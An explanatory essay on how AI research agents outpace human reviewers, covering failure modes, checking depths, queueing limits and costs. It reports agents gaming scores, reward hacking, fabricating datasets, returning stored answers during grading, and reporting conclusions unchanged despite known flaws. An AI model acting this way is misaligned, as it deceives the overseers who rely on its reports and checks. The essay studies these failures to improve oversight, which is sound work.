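# Human review as a bottleneck when AI agents run experiments faster than people can check them

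## What has to be checked when AI agents run experiments

Machine learning researchers run experiments by changing something about how a model learns, training the model, and measuring whether it got better at some task. AI systems can now do this work too. A research agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that works in a loop, using tools for running code and searching the literature to plan and carry out experiments with little supervision. Many agents can work in parallel around the clock, but the people responsible for their output read no faster than before. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) estimate in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that they would need months to review what their own agents produced in a few weeks.

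A reviewer accepts or rejects a result, which is one claim together with the experiment behind it. A check is anything done to find out whether the result is right. Which checks are worth doing depends on what tends to go wrong.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a small language model gets better at competition mathematics if it sees its training problems in order from easy to hard. The agent looks up earlier work, settles on a hypothesis and writes a training script. It trains one model on the ordered problems and another on the same problems shuffled, then tests both on 30 new problems. The shuffled model solves nine and the ordered model solves eleven. The agent writes a report concluding that ordering improves mathematical reasoning. A round like this can be quick. In a setup that the AI company Anthropic described in August 2026, each agent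 repeatedly proposes a method, trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and scores it.

An experiment can fail before any code is written, because the agent may design a test that has little to do with the hypothesis. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight combinations of model and agent software each attempt 100 research tasks from several sciences. They then used another AI agent to search the code, logs and reports of all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. In 52.5% of runs, the agent claimed that an experiment tested a hypothesis when it did not. In 68.1%, it replaced the measure the task called for with one it could meet. These counts are a bit noisy. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, the experts agreed with about 85% of the failures the judging agent flagged, and the judging agent missed about a fifth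 of the failures the experts found. Most of the tasks were open-ended and gave the agent no feedback on whether it was on track, which makes them harder than the mathematics example.

The code also has to be checked. Suppose a misplaced line gives the ordered model twice as many training steps as the shuffled one. Nothing crashes, and the two extra correct answers come from the longer training. The code can also do something quite different from what the report describes, which Fei and colleagues found in 72.1% of runs. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found a version of this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, using a task with a known maximum score. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a sound method should score about 80% or 70% at best, and gave the task to two open-source research systems. One of them, The AI Scientist v2, reported between 97% and 100%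 in four of its 20 runs. It had cut down the data it was given or made up its own dataset, without using the test answers, and the finished papers did not always mention the change.

Test data can also leak into the training set. If the agent collects extra training problems from the web and some are reworded versions of the 30 test problems, the model can recall answers instead of working them out. This raises its score, even if nobody intended the leak.

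Luck is the source of error that people most easily underestimate. Training and testing both involve random choices, which are determined by a number called the seed. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed at test time. On small tests, including a popular one that also has 30 problems, scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points, compared with a gain of under seven points in the example. For several published methods, the improvement was entirely within the range of scores that the original model got by chance.

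Results also vary with the training seed. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where agents train language models, the standard deviation across three training seeds was mostly one to three points but reached almost seven on coding. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained one configuration with three different seeds, and the results varied enough to invalidate five conclusions they had already written down.

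Agents can also reach a good score by a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. *PostTrainBench* (2026) applies the term to any way of raising a benchmark score without improving the model, such as training on test data or substituting a different model. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the tasks they gave agents. In one task, the same users appear in the training data and the public test data, so an agent can look up a user's earlier values instead of predicting new ones. Over three such tasks and seven agents, 57.1% of runs ended in reward hacking. An explicit rule against it only lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. These rates apply to tasks where a shortcut is available, which will not always be the case in ordinary research. A subtler form of shortcut is trying many variants and keeping whichever scores best on the test. When Luo and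 colleagues reversed the test scores of five candidate experiments and left the training and validation scores alone, The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials, compared with none before the reversal.

Finally, reviewers have to check whether the results support the conclusions in the write-up. Even if everything else went well, one small model solving two extra problems is not enough evidence for a claim about mathematical reasoning in general. Fei and colleagues found conclusions that the method did not support in 77.5% of runs. In 82.5% of runs, the agent found a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged.

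### Five depths of checking

An agent's experiment can be checked at several depths, and deeper checks generally take more work. A reviewer can read the report, audit the code and logs to see what the agent ran, or rerun the original code on the same data and seed or on fresh ones. In an independent replication, the reviewer tests the claim with a new implementation that doesn't rely on the original code. Someone can also test whether the finding holds elsewhere, such as on a larger model or a different kind of data.

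The wider literature uses different terms for some of these. According to *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), the Association for Computing Machinery uses "reproducibility" when a different team uses the same setup and "replicability" when both the team and the setup are different.

| Check | Bug in the code | Leaked test data | Lucky seed | Shortcut to the score | Unsupported conclusion |
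|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Rarely | Rarely | Only a warning, if one seed was used | Rarely | If the report's own numbers contradict it |
| Auditing code and logs | Often | Often | Reveals discarded runs | Often | Often |
| Rerunning the code | Seldom, if the bug has a steady effect | With fresh data | With new seeds | With fresh data | No |
| Independent replication | Yes, if the new code is sound | With different data | With new seeds | Usually | Partly |
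| Larger model or new data | Not if the code carries over | With new data | Usually | Usually | Shows how far the claim reaches |

Luo and colleagues tested how well a language model could detect four flaws, including leakage and after-the-fact selection, in projects made by AI agents. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed. From the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagging 30% of the sound ones. The model was a lightweight one from 2025 and the researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand, so a current model might do much better, but it still couldn't detect a flaw from the paper alone if the paper left out the evidence.

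Auditing an experiment requires access to the material behind it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of the 24 research systems they examined came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

A rerun on the same data and seed shows little more than that the code produced the reported numbers. In the example, the false gain from the doubled training steps would appear again in that rerun, and in a hundred reruns with new seeds. Fei and colleagues describe an agent whose script returned a stored answer by default and ran the real search only when a switch was on, which it never was during grading. A rerun of that script would return the stored answer again. New seeds do show when a result was due to luck, though, and fresh data is very good at exposing leaks and shortcuts. In the classification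 task that Prasad and colleagues built, accuracy typically dropped by 25 percentage points on hidden data in reward-hacked runs, compared with half a point in the other runs.

Independent replication removes the doubled training steps, since whoever writes the new script is unlikely to make the same mistake. But replication is slow, and *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes it as labour-intensive and little studied. The paper cites an attempt on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the random seed and the scale of the rewards changed how large the improvements looked. Replication also won't reveal an inflated score if both teams use the same contaminated test, and a replicator that is another copy of the same AI model may well repeat the original mistake. When two implementations disagree, somebody still has to work out which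 one has the bug.

A separate check is to test the finding in other settings, which helps show whether anyone should use it. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method that agents found also worked on new mathematics and coding tasks, though less well on coding, but it gave no statistically significant improvement on one of the company's production models. A failure like this doesn't make the original finding false, since ordering the problems might help small models and do nothing for large ones.

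None of the last three checks detects a bad inference. A rerun can confirm every number in a report even when the conclusion does not follow from them, so a person or another AI system still has to check the reasoning.

### The author as first reviewer

Scientific publishing has always relied on authors to do much of this checking before they submit a paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that in every publication system, the author is expected to check the work first and answer for it, with peer review as a second check. This used to be fairly safe, because someone who spent months producing a result could hardly avoid understanding it, and referees could get by with reading the paper.

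When agents run experiments, a person's signature on a report no longer reliably shows that they have read it. Someone can start 20 experiments in the evening, find 20 finished reports in the morning, and sign all of them after reading three. A journal or a manager can't tell from the signatures which three were read. Adding referees doesn't solve this, because a referee has less time for each result than its author does.

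Mo (2026), in *Position*, writes that peer review also depends on being able to question the author, whose reputation suffers if the answers are wrong. An agent will answer questions, but it has no career to damage if it is wrong, and its answers may not reflect how it reached the result.

There are signs of this inside AI companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's research and development work. A model leads a task when it completes most of it while a human supervises and approves. The paper notes that a human can supervise and approve work without understanding it. It also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who admits that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

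Evidence is mixed on whether agents can do the first check themselves. The agents that Fei and colleagues studied mostly found their own critical flaws but reported the conclusion anyway. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents found and corrected every error that the two know of in their material, some of them major, before a person had looked. It probably matters that Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent with no memory of the work review each result, and that their instructions required corrections, whereas nothing forced the agents in the other study to revise. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents also ran on newer models and did mostly theoretical work. But no person has independently reviewed all of their material, so nobody knows how many errors the agents missed.

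### When the result is about safety

Scalable oversight is a related problem. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) gives the usual definition, which is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The concern there is that the work will be too difficult for people to judge. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does, and they know of no research on extending human oversight to that volume.

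Both problems arise in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading plan in which agents do a growing share of this research. Each generation of agents would help show that the next is safe, and people would hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at all the relevant tasks.

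An undetected error does more damage in a safety assessment than in the mathematics example. If a company wrongly believes that ordered training data helps, it will train a few models that way, see no improvement and drop the idea, having wasted some computing time. Later work corrects many scientific errors like this. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment lacks such a safe feedback loop, because developers use it to decide whether to deploy a system. If the assessment is too optimistic, a dangerous system may be in use before anyone finds the mistake.

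Anthropic's August 2026 agents worked on problems where a public benchmark measures whether a fix works, partly so that this would not depend on fallible human judgement. People still have to judge what a good score means. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they measure stand-ins, such as honesty on test questions, and then judge how much these reveal about the behaviour they cannot test. Bowkis and colleagues class this as a hard-to-supervise task, meaning that it lacks clear criteria for success and people make systematic errors in judging it. A reviewer could audit the code behind an honesty score, rerun it and replicate the result, find nothing wrong, and still misjudge whether the system is safe.

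## How a review backlog forms

A few qualified people have to do all of this checking within their working hours. If agents deliver *r* results a day and reviewers finish *m* a day, the backlog of unchecked results grows by *r* − *m* every day. For the researcher who finds 20 finished reports each morning and gets through three of them, the backlog grows by 17 a day and reaches 340 after 20 working days. If the agents stopped then, the researcher would need about 113 more working days to clear it.

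A backlog can be long without growing. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2013 study in which papers took an average of 9 to 18 months, depending on the field, to get from submission to publication. That delay can stay the same for years if papers leave the queue as fast as they enter it. But if 20 results arrive each day and three leave, each day's results wait longer than the previous day's. Those that arrive on the 20th day are reviewed about five months later.

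### The most that a checking rule allows

A team can avoid this by checking only some of its results. Suppose it checks a share *q* of them, each check takes *t* hours, and its reviewers have *C* hours a day between them. Checking then takes *r·q·t* hours a day. This can't exceed *C*, so the team can keep to its rule only while

*r* ≤ *C* / (*q·t*)

A team with six reviewer-hours a day and two hours per check can handle three results a day if it checks all of them, or 30 if it checks one in ten. The table uses made-up checking times to show what share of results six hours would cover if 20 arrived every day.

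| Time per check | Checks per day | Share of the 20 results |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | All of them |
| 1 hour | 6 | 30% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 15% |
| 8 hours | 0.75 | About 4% |
| 24 hours | 0.25 | About 1% |

The right-hand side of the formula doesn't include the agents' speed, so a team that buys faster agents and changes nothing else gets more results but not more checked results.

The real limit is somewhat lower than the formula gives, because some results need more than one check. If a quarter of all checks end with a correction that needs another check, each result takes 1.33 checks on average, and a reviewer who does three checks a day clears only 2.25 results.

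Results also arrive in bursts. In the simplest model from queueing theory, where arrivals are random and some checks take much longer than others, a result spends an average of 1/(*m* − *r*) days between arriving and passing its check. If a reviewer can check three results a day (*m* = 3), that average is two thirds of a day when 1.5 results arrive daily (*r* = 1.5), more than three days when 2.7 arrive, and ten days when 2.9 arrive. So a team that hires just enough reviewers for the average day will have a backlog most of the time.

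A team that exceeds the limit may not notice any backlog, because people under pressure check less carefully. If the researcher with 20 reports spends 18 minutes on each instead of two hours, they can sign them all by the end of the day. But 18 minutes is enough time to do little more than read the report, which rarely reveals a bug or a leak.

### Why faster agents help less and less

Amdahl's law, which comes from parallel computing, gives a related limit. If a share *s* of the old effort can't be shortened and everything else becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes

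1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times faster. Suppose an experiment used to take a researcher 50 hours, of which ten, or 20%, went on checking. If agents do the other 40 hours of work ten times faster, the total falls to 14 hours, which is 3.6 times faster. If they do it a hundred times faster, the total is 10.4 hours, or 4.8 times faster. Even if they did it instantly, the ten hours of checking would remain, so the whole can never go more than five times faster.

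This is the same limit as before, applied to one researcher. A researcher who does everything finishes one result every 50 hours, while one who only checks finishes one every ten hours. The second figure is the rate *C*/(*q·t*) gives when every result gets a ten-hour check.

The 20% is only an example, and the limit in practice is probably tighter than it implies. When people ran their own experiments, they did much of the checking while they debugged the code and looked at early numbers, and nobody recorded that time as checking. A reviewer who lacks that background on an agent's experiment may need 20 hours instead of ten, which would limit the maximum speedup to a factor of 2.5.

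When a person must check every result, ten times as many results need ten times as much checking. Gustafson's law, a well-known reply to Amdahl's law, doesn't apply to this kind of review. The law is based on the fact that people with faster computers often take on larger problems instead of solving the old ones sooner. In many computing jobs, the part that can't be shortened stays the same size as the problem grows, so it matters less and less.

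Amdahl's law takes the share *s* as given. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, tries to explain where it comes from. Liang treats a task as a series of *E* separate decisions. For some share of them, written ν and called novelty, the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to spell it out. The person also has to check the output, correct mistakes and break the task into pieces that an agent can handle. Each of these jobs has a cost per decision, so total human effort is

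*H* = (ν + *c*<sub>check</sub> + *c*<sub>correct</sub> + *c*<sub>split</sub>) · *E*

Better agents can greatly reduce the human effort per decision, but a task twice as big still takes twice the effort. In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and the person spends 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort needed to spell out one novel decision. With a much more accurate agent that also catches 80% of its own mistakes, this falls to 0.36. Of that, 0.30 goes to spelling out the novel decisions, which greater accuracy does not reduce.

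Liang chose these numbers, and the simulations only confirm what the assumptions imply. Liang acknowledges this, calling the proportional growth "essentially bookkeeping". The bolder claim is that human effort stays in proportion to the size of the task until all four costs reach zero, and only then drops to a small constant. Liang considers this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. In Liang's view, the model would most likely fail if an agent learned what the person wanted during a task, because the person would then have less and less to explain.

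Liang's assumption that a person has to inspect at least some fixed fraction of the output is also open to doubt. Liang grants that automated tests and formal proofs can remove this need for some tasks, but claims that even learning how far to trust an agent takes experience in proportion to the amount of work. That claim is too strong, because a reviewer can estimate the error rate in a large batch of results from a random sample, and the size of the sample hardly depends on the size of the batch. But a reviewer who knows that about 5% of 10,000 results are wrong still doesn't know which ones, so a team that needs every result to be right is still in the situation Liang describes.

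The model also shows why it is risky to let agents build on results that are still in the queue. If each step in a chain has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 100 steps are all right is 0.6%. At 99% per step, it is about 37%. To keep the chance of an unbroken chain above 80%, someone has to check the work every four steps at 95% and every 22 steps at 99%. Many experiments don't depend on earlier ones, so this won't apply to a whole backlog. But an agent that bases each experiment on the last can go far past the fourth step while 340 results are waiting.

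### The agent swarms at Purdue

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe the most detailed real case, from their own work at Purdue University. They gave agents a description of a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers (which the agents usually built themselves), and access to a computer with the field's software. They told the agents to make substantial, original and correct contributions and not to stop when they had something publishable. Every result had to pass a review by a fresh agent. The two researchers supplied no scientific ideas and corrected no science. They ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents on one machine with ordinary subscriptions, and they estimate from the logs that thousands of agents took part.

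Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the two people reading them could get through in a week. After a few weeks, the agents had produced 45 potential papers in five areas, including optimisation and thermodynamics, along with eight proposals for laboratory programmes in catalysis. Of the 45 papers, 22 were complete drafts, nine were covered in one long summary document, and 14 were still notes. The drafts and documents came to about 1,700 pages in total.

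Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that each of these 53 items would take three working days to check for correctness, novelty and usefulness, including making sure any problems are fixed. One person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, reviewing ten to eleven pages a day. They think three days is more likely too short than too long for a paper-length draft.

If "a few weeks" means 20 working days, the agents produced 2.65 items a day. At three days per review, eight full-time reviewers would have been needed to keep pace. The two authors could have reviewed a quarter of the output if they had done nothing else.

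The estimate of eight reviewers depends heavily on the guess that each item takes three days to review. At one day per item, three reviewers would have been enough, and at a full working week per item it would have taken 13. The estimate also assumes that any reviewer can check any item. Only 37 of the 53 items are in optimisation, the authors' own field. The others are in areas of physical science that colleagues in their department work on, and an expert in optimisation can do little to help review a proposal in catalysis.

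Adding people also creates more work. Liang extends the model to teams, where each extra member has to coordinate with the others and absorb what their agents produce. With one set of illustrative numbers, the team size that finishes a task soonest falls from 100 people without AI to about 18 when agents make each person ten times as productive. The exact figures mean little, but reviewers of related papers do have to keep track of each other's findings, and the calculation that gives eight leaves this out.

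Review didn't slow the agents down, because they never waited for it. The usage limits on the subscriptions did, and Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that the runs spent most of their calendar time waiting for those limits to reset. Without the limits, the agents could presumably have produced at least twice as much in the same period, and keeping pace would have taken at least 16 reviewers.

The number of items and pages is a count, but the three days is an estimate of review work that nobody has yet done, and the 160 days and the eight reviewers are calculated from it. The two have checked part of the material and found no major scientific error in it. A proof assistant, a program that verifies a proof step by step, has also accepted some of the proofs. As the two point out, this doesn't establish what fraction of the rest is sound.

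The results also kept changing while they waited for review. In one project, agents built a method for producing lower bounds on optimisation problems, with certificates that a separate program could check. They reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit by other agents found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the program and withdrew the claim. Only 188 of the original bounds remained valid, and a new round of computation brought the total to 203. A person who had carefully reviewed the first version would have had to start again. This is one argument for having agents check their own work several times before a person reviews it.

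The experiment doesn't fit Liang's model perfectly. In the simulation with the more accurate agent, people spend most of their effort spelling out what to do in novel situations. In the experiment, the agents chose their own problems and the researchers told them almost nothing. Giving instructions therefore took very little effort, at least if the results turn out to be as new as they look, and checking took almost all of it. Liang anticipates this case and argues that someone, or something, still has to verify the results of such exploration.

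### How much of the output people read

Other projects have reported the share of results that people looked at. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) describes a system built mostly at Google that takes a problem from a published machine learning paper, looks for a better method, runs the experiments and writes a new paper. Given 107 problems from major conferences, the system improved on the published method in 86 cases and wrote a paper for each. AI reviewers scored all 86 papers, and nine human reviewers scored 33 of them (38%).

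The 33 papers are those from a single conference, NeurIPS 2025, so they aren't a random sample of the 86. Reviewers rated each paper from 1 to 5 on matters such as the soundness of the method and the breadth of the experiments. The average rating for overall readiness for a top conference was 3.7, and the average rating in comparison with accepted human papers was exactly at parity. These quality ratings don't show how many of the results are wrong, and nobody can work out *t* from them without knowing how many hours the reviewers spent.

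ScientistTwo shows how much of a backlog comes from running many agents at once. It takes about two and a half days to work through one problem. At an 80% success rate, a single copy running without a break would write a little over two papers a week. A reviewer who needed three working days per paper would finish between one and two a week, and so would almost keep up. A second copy would double the output, and the reviewer would fall far behind. At three days each, all 86 papers would keep one reviewer busy for 258 working days, which is more than a year.

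*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) used an automated review to screen papers from several autonomous research systems. Only the ten papers that passed went to human experts, and each received three expert reviews. The experts knew that AI had written the papers, and they were markedly more critical than the automated review had been. Screening papers this way saves a great deal of reading, but the experts saw only papers that had passed, so their reviews can't show whether the automated review rejected any good ones.

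Two projects in mathematics show that reviewers' load depends on how many candidates arrive, even when few of them are good. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a system that drew about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers. Automated grading selected 77 results, experts reviewed 15 of them, and one later turned out to be already known. In the other project, an AI system went through 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct and 13 were meaningful, most of them rediscoveries. That is about 15 gradings for every meaningful solution. AI has become much better at mathematics since then, so the ratio is probably better today. But in any field, *r* in the formula is the number of all candidates, so if only one in 15 is useful, *r* is 15 times the number of useful results.

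### How much time checking takes up

Most scientists ask an AI system for help with one task at a time instead of running many agents at once. In several studies, researchers have tried to find out how much checking this help involves.

The largest survey on the question appears in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The 637 scientists surveyed in the United States and Britain reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the output. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three quarters a week.

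On the whole, the respondents save time with AI even after checking its output. More than half of those who save time spend a quarter or less of it on checking. Scientists mostly use the time they save for more research, which produces more to check.

These numbers rely on memory, though, and people are bad at remembering how long their work took. The best evidence comes from a 2025 randomised trial in software, recounted by Liang and run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is a poor guide to 2026. The developers' misjudgement is a better reason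 for caution, since scientists aren't obviously more accurate at judging their own time.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) uses OpenAI data on what scientists do, rather than what they recall doing. It analyses over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientist came back to ask for clarification, a check or a revision. This happened more often when the task called for more scientific expertise. These follow-ups can't be converted into hours spent checking, because they include requests for clearer explanations, which aren't checks, and exclude checks made outside the chat, such as testing an answer in the laboratory. It is unknown what happened after the other two thirds of requests.

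Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The 88% can't be used in Amdahl's law, because it is the share of changes that a person had some part in, and the law needs the share of working time that can't be shortened. Someone might spend a minute on one change and a week on another. If each change took only a few minutes of a person's time, 88% would be compatible with a very large speed-up.

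Data on how long software teams take to review code would be a better fit, since checking code is a large part of auditing an experiment, but independent evidence that isolates this step is scarce. Liang attributes the slowdown in METR's trial to the effort of specifying and verifying the work. This is plausible, but the trial measured the total time for each task, so it can't show how much of the slowdown came from review.

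Two larger data sets that Liang cites have a similar weakness. In DORA, a Google survey of about 39,000 professionals, 75% said that AI made them more productive, but each 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 1.5% drop in teams' rate of software delivery and a 7.2% drop in its stability. Faros AI, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams, collected data from more than 10,000 developers. The developers wrote more code with AI, but their companies did not deliver measurably faster.

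A backlog of code awaiting review would explain this, but so would extra code of little value, or waits for testing, managers' decisions or other teams. Both data sets date from 2025 or earlier, and Faros AI has a commercial interest in the subject. The data show that writing code faster didn't make the whole process faster, which is Amdahl's point, but they don't establish that review was the bottleneck.

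### Where something else sets the pace

In much of science, reading all the results would not speed up the work. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly half of the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Unlike the queue at Purdue, these hypotheses are waiting for experiments, so reading them faster doesn't shorten the wait. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also concludes from the survey that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

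A search for drugs against liver fibrosis, a kind of scarring, shows that reading proposals can be a small part of checking them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, describes the search. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat the disease, and Google's Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes hypotheses, picked three. Anyone could have read the list in a minute, but checking it took tests on living human liver cells. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped, and two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring.

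Cells take time to grow and chemical reactions take time to finish, and many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need. Google DeepMind concludes that laboratory work limits the speed of much of science. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes experimental validation as expensive and slow. Liang's model leaves out physical work, so it describes only part of the delay in these fields.

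In machine learning, review backlogs form where experiments are short and many can run at once, as with the 30-minute training runs that Anthropic's agents used. A team that trains one large model for a month has plenty of time to read the report on the previous one.

Mathematics is at the other extreme, because nobody has to wait for a cell culture and a computer can do much of the checking. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow after an 88-hour search. Writing the proof in a form that a computer could verify, and verifying it, took another 17 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Human mathematicians were still working through the 166-page report weeks later. Thang Luong, who led the work on one of Google DeepMind's mathematical agents, expects a future of "proof indigestion", in which AI makes breakthroughs faster than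 people can review them. Once a computer has verified a proof, though, people read it mostly to understand it. Anyone who only needs the theorem can use it before then, provided that someone has confirmed that the computer checked the right statement.

Robotic laboratories might eventually bring the rest of science closer to this, although Google DeepMind notes that they suit only some fields and are still expensive and at an early stage. They can also move the bottleneck back to the people who interpret the measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists examined the published data and disputed that the compounds were new, and the journal later issued a correction.

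## What a check costs compared with the original experiment

Besides a reviewer's time, a check may need graphics processors to retrain a model and agents to read or write code. The cost ratio is the cost of checking a result divided by the cost of producing it. At a ratio of 0.1, a team can check ten results for the cost of producing one. At a ratio of 10, a team that checks every result spends about 91% of its budget on checks.

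Both costs have three parts. Compute (*G*) is the price of the processor time for training and testing models. Machine labour (*A*) is the price of running the agents, which AI companies usually charge for by the amount of text a model reads and writes. Human labour is the number of hours people work (*H*) times their hourly pay (*w*). So

cost ratio = (*G*<sub>check</sub> + *A*<sub>check</sub> + *w·H*<sub>check</sub>) / (*G*<sub>make</sub> + *A*<sub>make</sub> + *w·H*<sub>make</sub>)

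The researcher in the earlier 50-hour example spent 40 hours producing a result and ten hours checking it, so the ratio of checking cost to production cost was 0.25, leaving compute aside. If agents do the 40 hours of work for the price of one hour of the researcher's time, the ratio rises to ten, even though the check still takes ten hours.

### One result, several checks

Suppose the agent in the mathematics example tries 100 ways of ordering the training problems, and each takes half an hour of training on one processor. The search uses 50 processor-hours. The team then wants to check the ordering that scored best. The table shows how much compute the check would take, assuming training time grows in proportion to model size.

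| Check on the winning ordering | Processor-hours | Compared with one training run | Compared with the whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the saved model on fresh problems | Almost none | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Exact rerun | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Five new seeds each for the winner and the shuffled model | 5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| The same ten runs on a model eight times larger | 40 | 80 | 0.8 |

The last column applies if the team only wants the winner. Rerunning the winner *k* times after a search of *n* equally long runs takes *k*/*n* of the search's total run time, so a few reruns add very little to a long search. These reruns are important because the highest of 100 noisy scores is probably inflated by luck. But if the team plans to use all 100 results, for instance to learn which kinds of ordering help, it has to check them all, and the ratio for one training run applies.

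An independent replication needs about as much compute as a rerun, but somebody has to write and debug the new code. That can take a person days, even for an experiment whose model trains in half an hour. Expert reading requires only human labour and no compute.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Anthropic's April 2026 study of automated alignment researchers illustrates what these checks require, because it put a few of the agents' methods through several further tests. The task was to have a weak AI model teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. A training method scores 0 if the strong model is no better than its teacher afterward, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

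Two researchers first spent seven days improving four of the most promising published methods, and reached 0.23. Anthropic then gave the same problem to nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Each had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, storage for code, and a server that scored any method it submitted. Each also got a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

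The agents could try so many ideas because the server scored them without human review. But a high score didn't always mean the method was legitimate. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a task about judging whether code was correct, an agent ran the code against some tests and read off the answer. The researchers found and disqualified these entries, but the $18,000 doesn't include the time they spent on this.

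The original score came from chat tasks, so Anthropic then tested the two highest-scoring methods on mathematics and coding. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human-tuned method's score. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding.

Finally, the researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. This is weak evidence against the agents' methods in general, because even if half of them worked at that scale, a single trial would fail half the time. Anthropic also notes that its scoring in this trial was quite simple, but says that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, which would explain a failure like this. Deciding between these explanations would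 take more trials on production models, each presumably far more expensive than an experiment on the original four-billion-parameter model.

### Fewer methods at each stage

Chen, Wen and Kirchner narrowed their candidates in a similar way in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 study with the 30-minute training runs. They had agents look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. An automatic evaluator scored every method that met the rules. The researchers then compared the leading methods on a hidden benchmark, and tested only the best of them on larger models and in simulated conversations of up to five turns.

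| Test | Anthropic, April 2026 | Chen and colleagues, August 2026, for each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic score during the search | Every method the agents submitted | About 150 methods |
| New tasks or hidden benchmark | 2 methods | The leading methods |
| Larger or production model | 1 method | 1 method |

The largest model in the August study's follow-up tests was 4.7 times the size of the one the agents had worked on. If training time grows in proportion to model size, training all 150 methods on the larger model would take 4.7 times as much compute as the search, but training only the winner would take about 3% of the search's compute.

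This saves money, but it can also discard good methods. A method that came 20th in the search might have been the best on the larger model, but nobody tested it there. We learn from the expensive tests how the selected method performs, but almost nothing about the other 149.

### What an hour costs

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The $4 covers only the use of the AI model, while the $22 in the April study also includes training costs, so the difference doesn't mean that agents became five times cheaper in four months.

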